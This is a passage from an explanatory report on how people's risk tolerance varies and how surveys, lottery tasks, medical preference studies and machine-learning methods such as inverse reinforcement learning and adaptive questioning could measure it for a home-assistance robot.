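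On average, women rated their willingness to take risks about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than men did, or roughly 0.6 points. This gap is a poor guide to individuals. If answers followed a bell curve, the woman would still be more willing to take risks in about 43% of randomly chosen pairs of a woman and a man. Willingness also fell with age, most for sport and leisure and relatively little for money. Everyone answered in the same year, so the comparison can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. Some older people may also have given lower ratings because they thought a fall would hurt them more, not because they were less tolerant of risk.

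Sex, age and height together explained only about 12% of the variation in the answers. (Taller people were more willing to take risks.) Adding income, wealth, education, health and many other facts raised this to 17%. A robot with all of this information about its owner still could not predict her attitude to risk well.

Nationality is not much more helpful for predicting a person's risk tolerance. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries for *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, combining a self-rating with a series of hypothetical choices between a lottery and a sure sum. People in sub-Saharan Africa averaged 0.34 standard deviations above the world mean, and people in Eastern Europe 0.12 below it. But differences between countries accounted for only 9% of the variation among individuals. The other 91% includes measurement error, so it somewhat overstates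 how much people in the same country differ. Women were less tolerant of risk than men in almost every country, though the size of the gap varied. PsyPost's *Study of 77 countries examines how hardship impacts risk taking* describes research that found smaller differences between men and women, and between old and young, in countries such as Nigeria, Mali and Pakistan.

### Bold on a mountain, cautious with money

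Economists have usually assumed that one risk preference governs all of a person's choices, but many psychologists have doubted it. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a day of tests in Basel and Berlin. The 39 measures included questionnaires, games that mostly paid real money, and reports of habits such as smoking and gambling. The researchers looked for a general factor, a single underlying trait that would make a person score high or low on many measures, as general intelligence does on tests of ability.

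The study found a general factor of risk tolerance, along with seven narrower factors for health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work and choices between lotteries. Scores on the general factor were stable, with a correlation of 0.85 among 109 people who repeated the tests six months later (1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to the others). The general factor accounted for 61% of the variation that the model explained, but the model explained only 31% of the total, so the general factor's share of all variation was about 19%. Scores in the games were barely related to the general factor, which raises doubts about how well the games measure risk tolerance.

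The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking Scale (DOSPERT) asks about risky behaviour in five areas of life: ethics, finance, health and safety, recreation, and social life. In *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference*, Frey, Duncan and Weber (2020) analysed the answers of 3,123 American adults recruited online. A model with one general factor and six specific ones, including separate factors for gambling and investing, explained 44% of the variation. The specific factors accounted for 62% of that explained variation and the general factor for 38%. The specific factors' share is large partly because the questionnaire's designers chose questions to tell the areas apart. People do have an overall attitude to risk, but it explained only about 17% of all the variation in their answers.

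The formula *v* > *k* × *r* shows how someone with a single risk tolerance can be bold on a mountain and cautious with money. Suppose a climber wants at least $10 for each micromort, and she believes a weekend on the mountain carries 20 micromorts. She goes because the weekend is worth $500 to her, which is more than the $200 she requires. A friend with the same *k* and the same belief stays home because the weekend is worth only $50 to him. The climber may also have trained for years and believe, perhaps correctly, that she faces less danger than other people would. Investing her savings would give her no thrill and make no use of her skill, so she keeps them in the bank.

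Some evidence supports this account. Frey and colleagues found that the recreational factor correlated with a desire for thrills and adventure, while the health factor, which covered smoking and drinking, correlated with trouble holding back impulses. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the German study, pointed to differences in risk perception as a neglected cause of risky behaviour. But this evidence doesn't rule out real differences in tolerance. The climber might accept danger to herself but refuse to gamble with money her children will need.

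Either way, a robot can learn little from the woman's bank account about how much risk she would accept on a ladder. In the German survey, the question about health risks predicted smoking better than the general question did. The general question was still the best all-round measure, because it predicted every behaviour that Dohmen and colleagues examined, including holding shares, being self-employed, playing sport and smoking. A robot would do best to ask about the specific activity and use the general question when it can't.

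A manufacturer might prefer to offer a few ready-made settings. Frey, Duncan and Weber found that four risk profiles described 66% of their participants, so a robot that offered only those four settings would have no good one for the remaining third. The most cautious group was 71% female with an average age of 39, and the boldest was 26% female with an average age of 30. With other characteristics held constant, a man's odds of being in the boldest group rather than the most cautious one were 5.9 times a woman's. Comparing these two extremes makes the sexes look more different than comparing averages would.

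### Prudence and temperance

Even within one area of life, a single number for risk aversion can be an incomplete measure of a person's attitude to risk. For example, a lottery with four equally likely prizes of 30, 70, 100 and 100 has the same average (75) and the same variance as one with equally likely prizes of 50, 50, 80 and 120. Someone who cared only about the average and the variance would be indifferent between them, but many people prefer the second because the first can leave them with only 30.

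Economists use *prudence* to mean a preference for taking an unavoidable gamble when one is otherwise well off. Suppose a person has an even chance of receiving 50 or 100, and a gamble of plus or minus 20 must be added to one of those outcomes. A prudent person would rather add it to the 100. By analogy, a prudent woman who has to climb a ladder this month would do it when she feels strong, not when she has a bad cold. *Temperance* is a preference for keeping two independent gambles apart. A temperate person would rather face one gamble if a coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails than face both on heads and neither on tails. In expected utility theory, risk aversion corresponds to a negative second derivative of the utility function, prudence to a positive third derivative, and temperance to a negative fourth.

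*Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) reports measurements of risk aversion, prudence and temperance in 658 pupils aged 10 to 21 at four German schools. Each pupil made 18 choices between a sure sum and a lottery with two equally likely prizes, and the researchers used these choices to draw the pupil's utility curve. They estimated that 70% were risk-averse, 67% prudent and 57% temperate. Girls scored higher than boys on all three, by 0.26, 0.21 and 0.17 standard deviations, while age made no difference.

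The pupils also answered questions about their everyday behaviour. Those who were one standard deviation more prudent scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on unhealthy behaviour and 0.16 lower on compulsive smartphone use. Risk aversion had no clear link with either. A study that measured only risk aversion, as most have, would therefore have missed the link between attitudes to risk and health, because two pupils can dislike uncertainty equally and still differ in how much they mind a bad situation getting worse. The correlation between risk aversion and prudence was only 0.56, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

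Schneider and Sutter also asked the 0-to-10 question from the German survey. Among pupils with the same risk aversion, those who were more prudent or temperate rated themselves less willing to take risks. In ordinary speech, "risk" covers all three attitudes, which may explain why one vague question often predicts behaviour better than a careful lottery does.

The links with health are small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in behaviour, and are based on teenagers' self-reports. Prudence doesn't always mean taking more precautions. The more prudent pupils were less likely to guard against minor problems later the same day, for example by packing food for a long journey. Some economic models predict this, because a prudent person may prefer to save her resources for whatever goes wrong. A robot that saw its owner skip a small precaution could easily conclude, wrongly, that she doesn't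 mind risk.

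## How a person's risk tolerance is measured

A robot that can't tell its owner's attitude to risk from a precaution she skipped could ask her about it or give her a test. Economists call both elicitation. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, sort existing measures into three types. Propensity measures ask people how willing they are to take risks, frequency measures ask how often they do risky things, and behavioural measures have them choose between gambles, usually for money. Medical researchers have developed other methods for risks to the body.

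### Asking about attitudes and habits

The quickest method is a single question, such as the 0-to-10 rating in the German survey. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could turn the answer directly into a setting. In their example, a travel assistant gets someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone who answers 4 to 6 three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. Similarly, a home robot could leave someone who answers 9 to use her stepladder alone, and suggest that someone who answers 1 wait for help.

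The question takes seconds to answer and requires no arithmetic, but each person decides what counts as a risk and what a 7 means. A retired roofer may call herself a 4 because she is comparing herself with other roofers. *How people know their risk preference* explains that people infer their own preference from their experiences. The answer is informative because it sums up decades of real choices, but those experiences may be out of date.

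Questions about past behaviour are more concrete. A health survey may ask how many alcoholic drinks a person has had in the last seven days, and Clatterbuck and colleagues' travel assistant could ask how often its user misses flights. A home robot could ask how many times its owner climbed the ladder last month and whether anybody held it. People forget such details, especially the options they turned down. They also remember surprising or unpleasant events better than ordinary ones, and they like to make a good impression, though perhaps less so when a machine is asking. Behaviour also depends on opportunity. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that owning a car gives a person more chances to drive dangerously. Similarly, a woman without a ladder may report no climbs even if she is willing to take risks.

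Frequent risk-taking may also have little to do with risk tolerance. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) asked 760 people about their personalities, their willingness to take risks and how often they took various risks. Impulsivity, the tendency to act without forethought, was the best predictor of risky behaviour, followed by thrill-seeking and willingness to take health risks. General willingness to take risks predicted behaviour on its own, but added nothing once the other traits were included. This fits with Dohmen and colleagues' finding that the general question is a good all-round predictor, because the answer may partly reflect those other traits.

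The distinction matters to a soft paternalist because someone who climbs on impulse may not have decided that the light is worth the danger. A count of her climbs may therefore overstate the risk she would accept after a moment's thought.

### Choices between gambles

Economists have tended to trust people's choices more than their descriptions of themselves, particularly when the choices involve real money. The most popular test, from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), consists of ten choices between a safe lottery A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky lottery B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In each choice, both lotteries offer the same chance of their higher prize, and this chance rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

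| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | A |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | A |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | A |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | A |
| **5** | **50%** | **$1.80** | **$1.98** | **B: a risk-neutral person switches here** |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | B |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | B |
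| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | B |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | B |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | B |

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, picks A four times and then switches to B. A more cautious person switches later. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of the money picks A six times. By row 10 everybody should choose B, because it pays $3.85 for certain.

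In Holt and Laury's experiment, 66% of participants picked A more than four times. When the researchers multiplied the prizes by 20, the figure was 56% if the prizes were hypothetical and 81% if they were paid. People apparently failed to foresee how cautious they would be with $77 actually at stake. Some later experiments have found no difference between real and hypothetical prizes, but the result is a problem for protective systems, which can only ask hypothetical questions about harms such as a broken hip.

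A different test looks for a person's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that she finds exactly as good as a gamble. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, used a list of nine sure sums and an even chance of €15 or €5. Bisection needs fewer questions because each one halves the remaining range:

1. Would she rather have €10 or the gamble? She takes the €10, so her certainty equivalent is below €10.
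2. €7.50 or the gamble? She gambles, so it is above €7.50.
3. €8.75 or the gamble? She takes the €8.75.
4. €8.13 or the gamble? She gambles.

Her certainty equivalent is between €8.13 and €8.75. Since the gamble is worth €10 on average, she would give up between €1.25 and €1.87 to avoid the uncertainty. Simple bisection can't correct a mistaken answer. If she had carelessly chosen the gamble in the first question, every later question would have offered her more than €10.

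Other tasks look more like games. In the balloon task, the player earns a little money for each pump of a simulated balloon but loses it if the balloon bursts. The score is the average number of pumps. Holzmeister and Stefan used a similar game with 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb. A computer collects one box a second, each worth €0.50, until the player stops it. The player then gets nothing if the bomb is in one of the collected boxes. Stopping at 50 boxes gives an even chance of €25 and the highest average payoff, €12.50. A cautious player who stops at 30 has a 70% chance of €15 and an average payoff of €10.50. These games are easy to explain, but a player who just wants to see the balloon burst will appear to be risk-seeking.

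The behavioural measures that Bagaïni and colleagues found covered only 4 of their 14 areas of life, and those 4 mostly concerned money. Researchers cannot ethically run a laboratory game in which losing causes a serious injury, such as a broken hip.

### Questions about bodily harm

Health economists use the standard gamble to measure how bad an injury would be for someone. Suppose a fall left the woman in the hall unable to walk. An interviewer asks whether she would rather live with that or take an imaginary treatment that would either restore her completely or kill her. The interviewer varies the chance of success until she finds the two options equally good. If this happens at 95%, the injury has a utility of 0.95 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Losing the ability to walk is then 5% as bad as death for her, and a one-in-a-million chance of it counts as 0.05 micromorts.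 A robot could use such weights to add up the risks of injury and death.

The calculation assumes expected utility theory. If the woman instead follows Buchak's theory and squares the probability of the better outcome, the same answer gives the injury a utility of 0.95², or about 0.90, which makes it almost 10% as bad as death. The standard gamble can't show whether she minds the injury more or simply dislikes gambling with her life.

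A protective system mostly needs a measure of how much risk a person would accept for a particular benefit. Medical researchers call this the maximum acceptable risk. *Different diseases, different needs*, a study of preferences for gene therapy, measured it with a "probabilistic threshold technique". The researchers offered people a choice between two treatments, one better but riskier than the other, and varied the risk of the better one until they changed their minds. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, researchers asked people to imagine that they had painful joints and a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years. A treatment would lower that chance to 20% but had three possible harms. The researchers raised or lowered the risk of one harm at a time, keeping the other two fixed, until the person's choice changed.

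The same method works for stairs. Suppose the woman's bedroom is upstairs, and she could avoid the stairs by moving her bed to the living room. The interviewer asks whether she would keep using them if they added 1 in 1,000 to her chance of breaking a hip this year. She says yes at 1, 5, 10 and 20 in 1,000, but at 30 she would rather move the bed. Her maximum acceptable risk is therefore between 20 and 30 in 1,000 a year. If she uses the stairs four times a day, that comes to between 14 and 21 fractures per million trips.

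The robot can compare this range with its estimate of her real risk. She would accept the stairs if they add a risk of 8 in 1,000 but not 60 in 1,000, and the robot should tell her if the risk is that high. The question should be about the *added* risk because she could also break her hip downstairs.

Her maximum acceptable risk corresponds to *v*/*k* in the formula for the ladder. The threshold technique measures it without measuring *v* or *k* separately, so the answer applies only to the choice she was asked about. If her son installs a stairlift, climbing the stairs on foot will be worth less to her and her maximum will fall, although her attitude to risk hasn't changed. Her answer about the stairs is also a poor guide to what she would accept on a ladder.

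A discrete choice experiment measures several trade-offs at once. Each participant chooses repeatedly between treatments that differ in several ways, such as effectiveness, side effects and how often the patient takes them. The researchers then estimate how much weight each feature has in people's choices. In the simplest model, with a weight *β*₁ for each unit of benefit and *β*₂ for each percentage point of risk,

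maximum acceptable risk = (*β*₁ / *β*₂) × benefit.

*Quantifying Benefit-Risk Trade-Offs Toward Prophylactic Treatment Among Adult Patients With Hemophilia A* used this method in China. To reduce their bleeds from 12 a year to none, patients would accept a 4.6 percentage point increase in their risk of developing inhibitors, which are antibodies that stop treatment from working. To reduce their bleeds from 12 to 6, they would accept an increase of 2.3 points, so in both cases they would accept about 0.38 points of risk for each bleed avoided. They would also accept an increase of 2 points to need a dose once a week instead of three times, which means they would take on a serious medical risk for convenience alone. Someone who would rather change a light bulb today than on Sunday is also accepting risk for convenience.

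*Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* reports a similar experiment, in which patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, considered a treatment that would give them two more years without a relapse. Those willing to trade benefits against risks would accept up to an 8% chance (80,000 micromorts) of dying from the treatment if it left them with only minor limits on daily life. This figure leaves out patients who mostly chose whichever treatment was least likely to kill them. Older patients without a degree were more likely to be in that group, and younger graduates were more likely to trade.

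The patients who traded would instead accept up to a 30% chance of severe side effects that put them in hospital, but only if the treatment carried no risk of death. They would not accept this risk and their maximum risk of death together. If the weights add linearly, patients who face a 4% risk of death would accept only a 15% risk of hospital. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, warn that the usual maximums, calculated for one risk at a time, can mislead decision-makers in this way, and show how to calculate the combinations of risks that people would accept. A robot needs such combinations too, because a single fall from a ladder can break a hip, injure the head or kill.

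Regulators already have a use for these methods. According to *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy*, by 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance documents provided for using data on patients' preferences when weighing the benefits and risks of medical devices, but not of drugs. Such data can support approval of a risky device that many patients would choose. But the data describe a group of patients, each of whom can still refuse the device. A home robot would apply a measurement to one person, so the measurement would need to be much more accurate.

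### How far the measures agree

Bagaïni and colleagues combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people, many of whom had answered the same questions more than once over the years. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. They also calculated how strongly the measures correlated with one another.

| Kind of measure | Average reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same kind |
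|---|---|---|
| Propensity (self-rated willingness) | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency (reported behaviour) | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural (gambles and games) | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Different kinds of risk tolerance measures correlated with each other at only about 0.1 or less. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the lowest acceptable correlation between two measures of the same thing, and 0.8 as good reliability, meaning the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. Frequency measures varied most in reliability, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical acts. Gambles and games were less reliable than questionnaires about a person's mood.

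In 2017, Pedroni and colleagues called this kind of disagreement the "risk elicitation puzzle". They gave people six tests. According to Holzmeister and Stefan's summary of the study, the results differed substantially even after allowing for measurement error and participants' skill with numbers. People didn't consistently follow either expected utility theory or prospect theory from one test to the next. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* cites a comparison of six methods in which 88% of people switched between avoiding and seeking risk at least once. Pedroni and colleagues suggested that people may construct their preferences when asked, and that different tests lead them to construct those preferences in different ways.

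Psychologists had proposed this idea decades earlier to explain preference reversals. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $50. Many people choose the first when picking between them, but set a higher selling price for the second. If they had a fixed preference and reported it accurately, both methods would produce the same ranking.

The rival explanation is that people have stable preferences but report them with a lot of error. Perez, Hollard and Vranceanu (2021), in *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in Risk-Aversion Tasks?*, analysed 16 datasets in which people had taken the same test twice in one session. About half of the variation in scores was error on each of the four tests studied. People's attitudes are unlikely to have changed that much within a session.

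Error also limits how well two measures can agree. Even if they capture the same trait, their correlation can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two behavioural tasks with a reliability of 0.25, the limit is 0.25. The actual average correlation is 0.20, so error could explain most of the disagreement between behavioural tasks. But a self-rating and a behavioural task could reach 0.39, and a self-rating and a report of past behaviour could reach 0.60. Their actual correlations of about 0.1 are far too low for error alone to explain. This comparison is rough because it uses averages over very different measures, but Bagaïni and colleagues similarly found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Whether two measures covered the same area of life mattered much more.

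In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations on experiments that compared choices with stated prices. They note that errors can produce an apparent reversal even when everyone's preferences are stable. Suppose everybody slightly prefers the safe bet. If they make few errors when choosing but many more when naming prices, 90% may choose the safe bet while only 60% price it higher. Allowing for such errors, at least 80% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences. But when they used more detailed data on the same people's choices and prices, and assumed that preferences and errors followed bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. Choices looked more cautious than prices in about half of the sets and less cautious in the rest.

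Some of the variation may be deliberate. Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students four tests, and fewer than half of the comparisons between two tests showed the same risk preference, which is about as much disagreement as random draws would produce. But when asked, the students largely knew how risky their choices had been. A student who knows she took more risk in one test than in another isn't merely confused, although her knowing this doesn't explain why she wanted to.

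If error explains the disagreement, a robot should ask several questions and average the answers. If people instead construct their preferences on the spot, there is no existing number for averaging to uncover, and whoever designs the questions helps determine the answer. Error clearly accounts for a large part of the disagreement, but enough remains that the designer's influence can still do harm.

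### Wording, numbers and numeracy

In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they said the safe programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When they said 400 people would die under the same safe programme, only 22% preferred it. A robot could likewise tell the woman that she has a 97% chance of getting through the year without breaking a hip on the stairs, or a 3% chance of breaking one. Both statements are accurate, but the second may well make her more cautious.

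Asking for a price can affect the result just as much. Holt and Laury describe an experiment in which people demanded high prices to sell a gamble but offered low prices to buy one. Their selling prices suggested that they liked risk, while their buying prices suggested that they disliked it. Asking the woman what she would pay for a safer staircase could therefore give a very different result from asking how much she would need to be paid to accept a more dangerous one.

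The same risk can be stated accurately in many ways. An annual risk of 20 in 1,000 is also 2%, or 1 in 50. If it stays constant, it is about 18% over ten years, and at four trips a day it is about 14 in a million per trip. Few people convert between such figures in their heads, so someone who would accept 14 in a million might move her bed at 18%. The interviewer's starting point can also affect the answer. If the interviewer had begun at 100 in 1,000 and worked down, the woman might have agreed to use the stairs at 40, having already rejected much higher risks. Asking in both directions would then give a range of 20 to 40 in 1,000, which shows the uncertainty better than either answer alone.

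A company that wants fewer accidents and lawsuits has a reason to describe a risk in the most frightening way that is still accurate. Its customers would then appear to want the restrictions the company already preferred. To guard against this, the robot could show the risk in more than one form and for the period that matches the decision. For a single climb, it could compare the risk of one climb with that of a familiar activity.

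People who find numbers difficult may also get the wrong score. Someone who answers Holt and Laury's ten questions at random will pick the safe lottery five times on average, one more than a risk-neutral person, and so will look slightly cautious. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics undergraduates try two kinds of test, with 24 practice rounds between their first and final choices. Students who made mistakes when recording the results of the practice rounds for a list like Holt and Laury's tended to look more cautious afterwards. Mistakes had no such effect in a simpler test, in which students picked one gamble from five or six. Even among these economics students, a quarter completed only one of their two tests correctly.

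*The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* gives a reason to expect fewer problems of this kind with self-ratings, because people can answer from past experience instead of solving an unfamiliar puzzle. A robot that used a list of lotteries could mistake poor arithmetic for caution and restrict the people who found the test hardest. For similar reasons, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend against relying on hypothetical lotteries. They prefer simple questions about the area of life in which the system will act.

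### What one questionnaire can tell a robot

Suppose the woman answers 8 on the 0-to-10 question. The German average was 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the question has the average reliability of 0.61, the best estimate of her lasting attitude isn't 8 but

4.4 + 0.61 × (8 − 4.4) ≈ 6.6,

because an unusually high answer is likely to include some error in that direction. If attitudes and errors follow bell curves, there is a 95% chance that her true score is between about 4.3 and 8.9. That range touches three of Clatterbuck and colleagues' five categories, from the average traveller to the one who arrives an hour before the flight.

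The robot can still estimate a probability of about 97% that she is more willing to take risks than the average German. If she had scored equally far above average on a behavioural task with a reliability of 0.25, the probability would be only about 81%. Averaging three self-ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.8 if their errors are independent, but reaching the same reliability would take twelve behavioural tasks. The general factor that Frey and colleagues drew from 39 measures was more stable over six months than any of the behavioural tasks, according to *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*.

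Even a perfectly reliable score would be little help in judging whether the woman would accept the risk of climbing the ladder. "More willing than average" can't be converted into a number of micromorts, and she may have been thinking about money or travel when she answered. The robot can reasonably use the score to help decide how often to remind her to be careful, or which question to ask first. But to find out whether she would refuse a 180-in-a-million chance of a fall in exchange for a working light, it would have to ask her about the climb itself.

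A low score doesn't justify locking the cupboard either. Someone who answers 2 has described her temperament, perhaps accurately, but she hasn't agreed to let the robot stop her. She may be a cautious person who has thought about this particular climb and decided to make it.

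## How a machine can learn a person's risk tolerance

A questionnaire takes a few minutes, but a home robot may have years to learn its owner's risk tolerance. It can watch what she does, take instructions from her and ask what she thinks of its behaviour. Clatterbuck and colleagues match each of these methods to a way of training an AI system.

| Route | Data it needs | Example with the ladder |
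|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Records of what she did, ideally including the options she turned down | The robot notices that she climbs only in daylight |
| Instruction | A statement in words | "Only warn me if something is wrong with the ladder" |
| Preference modelling | Ratings or comparisons of options | She says whether a reminder or silence would have been better yesterday |

The simplest form of imitation copies a person's behaviour directly. A more ambitious form infers the preferences behind that behaviour, so that the system can apply them to new situations.

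Instruction needs much less data, but the woman has to know what she wants and be able to say it. Language models also tend to apply an instruction too broadly, so a request for fewer ladder warnings might also stop warnings about the stove. Some instructions have little effect. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), researchers told language models setting prices in an auction to be risk-seeking or risk-averse. The risk-seeking instruction raised the lowest price they would accept, but the risk-averse one produced almost the same prices as no instruction, apparently because the models were already cautious.

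Preference modelling suits people who recognise good behaviour when they see it but can't describe it. It works less well when the options are close in quality, because people then struggle to say which is better. For risk, the options are usually hypothetical lotteries, and a system trained on those would partly learn responses peculiar to the test. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore favour the other two methods: self-ratings, because they are stable and predictive, and real behaviour, because it involves the same kind of choices the system will make for the user. They would use a self-rating as the initial setting and then adjust it separately in each area of life, so that what a system learns from someone's investments never affects her health care.

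The argument against using lotteries to measure risk tolerance is stronger than the argument for inferring it from behaviour. A record of a woman's climbs is evidence about climbing, but it doesn't show why she climbed.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would explain a person's behaviour. Most versions assume that people care only about the average result. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) drops that assumption and infers both what a person wants to avoid and how much weight the person gives to bad outcomes. That weight can range from no more than their probability warrants to considering only the worst case. The method reproduced driving styles from risk-neutral to highly cautious, and it matched participants' behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when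 a collision was possible.

The formula *v* > *k* × *r* can show how such an inference works. People sometimes make mistakes, so suppose the woman climbs with probability

P(climb) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*v* − *k* × *r*) / *s*]),

where a larger *s* means more mistakes. The robot thinks the bulb is worth $60 to her, the climb carries 10 micromorts and *s* is $20. If her *k* is $4, the probability that she climbs is 73%. If it is $14, the probability is under 2%. Seeing her climb once therefore favours the lower *k* by about 40 to 1.

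That conclusion is only as reliable as the robot's assumptions about *v* and *r*. For example, three women might each climb a ladder to change a bulb, at an actual risk of 10 micromorts.

| | Ann | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least benefit she would accept per micromort (*k*) | $4 | $14 | $14 |
| Micromorts she believes the climb carries (*r*) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Value of climbing today over her next-best option (*v*) | $60 | $60 | $200 |
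| Benefit she requires (*k* × *r*) | $40 | $14 | $140 |
| What would help her | Holding the ladder | Telling her the real risk | Finding someone to change the bulb |

Ann has a high risk tolerance, while Beth is wrong about the risk. Carol has nobody to help her and would otherwise spend weeks in the dark. If a robot assumed that all three knew the risk and could wait for a visitor on Sunday, it would infer that each had a *k* below $6, which is true only of Ann.

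Watching more climbs under the same conditions wouldn't correct the robot's mistake, but watching under different conditions might. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) shows that behaviour only partly determines a person's attitude to risk, and that observing the same person in several environments narrows the range of attitudes that fit. If the robot tells all three women the real risk, Beth stays on the ground. If it also finds Carol a visitor for Sunday, climbing today is worth only $60 to her, so she waits, while Ann still climbs. Both steps would help the women even if the robot learned nothing from the results.

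A robot can't always separate these explanations by choosing the simplest one. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in a 2018 paper cited in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), argue that Occam's razor is not enough to infer the preferences of irrational agents. Knowing what a person believes can help, so the robot could ask Beth how dangerous she thinks the climb is. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of someone who rates a computer program highly because she has missed a security flaw. Her rating alone could mean that she doesn't mind the flaw, but a learner with information about what she noticed can sometimes recover her real preferences. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models, measuring how they turn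 perceived risk into a decision, whether or not the perception is accurate.

A learner can also look for especially informative situations. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that requests demonstrations likely to reveal the limits of a person's tolerance. It learned faster than one that made no such requests. But nobody should make a ladder more dangerous to see whether its owner still climbs it. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which uses ride-sharing as an example, also warns that people who face very risky options may stop taking part. In a home, asking the person is usually better than testing them with riskier options.

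### Choosing the next question

A robot that asked about every possible danger would soon be unwelcome, so it should choose questions that tell it a lot. Let *θ* be what it wants to know, and let *H* measure its uncertainty in bits. The expected information gain from a question *q* is

gain(*q*) = *H*(*θ*) − Σₐ P(*a* | *q*) × *H*(*θ* | *q*, *a*),

which is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after hearing the answer *a*. Suppose the robot thinks the highest chance of a fall the woman would accept for a new bulb is equally likely to be below 50 in a million, 50 to 100, 100 to 200, or above 200. That is two bits of uncertainty. Asking whether she would accept 100 in a million halves the possibilities and gains one bit, while asking about 200 gains 0.81 bits on average. If one answer in ten is a mistake, the question about 100 gains only 0.53 bits. The robot should then treat each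 answer as evidence and not as a final ruling, so that later answers can correct an early slip.

Language models make it possible to learn a person's risk tolerance in ordinary conversation. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and Zemel, 2025) trains a model to predict a person's later answers from their earlier ones. The model simulates possible answers to each candidate question, and the system asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty the most.

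Even the question with the most uncertain answer may reveal little about a person's risk tolerance. The robot may be unable to predict whether the woman prefers a chime or a spoken reminder, but finding out would reveal almost nothing about how much risk she accepts on a ladder. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) therefore distinguishes asking about whatever is most uncertain from asking about whatever reveals most about a person's other preferences. *VISTA* (2026) adds a rule that the system stops asking when the best remaining question would provide only a small fraction of the information that the best first question could.

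The evidence that such questioning works comes largely from simulations. In *BED-LLM* (2025), one language model questioned another that was playing a person with particular tastes in film. Choosing questions by information gain led to better-rated recommendations than simply prompting the model to ask, but no human viewer took part. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) reports that models also have their own biases in what they ask. A model that tends to ask about accidents could learn a lot about the woman's falls and never find out why she likes changing her own bulbs.

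### What language models can infer about one person

Language models might also guess a person's risk tolerance from facts they already have. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, sex, education, income and city of 1,307 people and asked the models to predict each person's choices between lotteries. The table shows average estimated risk aversion, where 0 means risk-neutral and higher numbers mean more cautious.

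| City | People | Actual | GPT-4o's prediction | o1-mini's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Seven of the eight predictions overestimated risk aversion. One lottery in Sydney offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5. Someone with the actual average risk aversion would have swapped it for a sure 7.3, but GPT-4o's estimate implies that they would have accepted 1.7. Prompts in Chinese made the predictions for Hong Kong and Nanjing worse. Both models are now old, but a better model can't learn much from these facts, since in the German survey even a long list of personal characteristics explained only 17% of the variation in people's attitudes.

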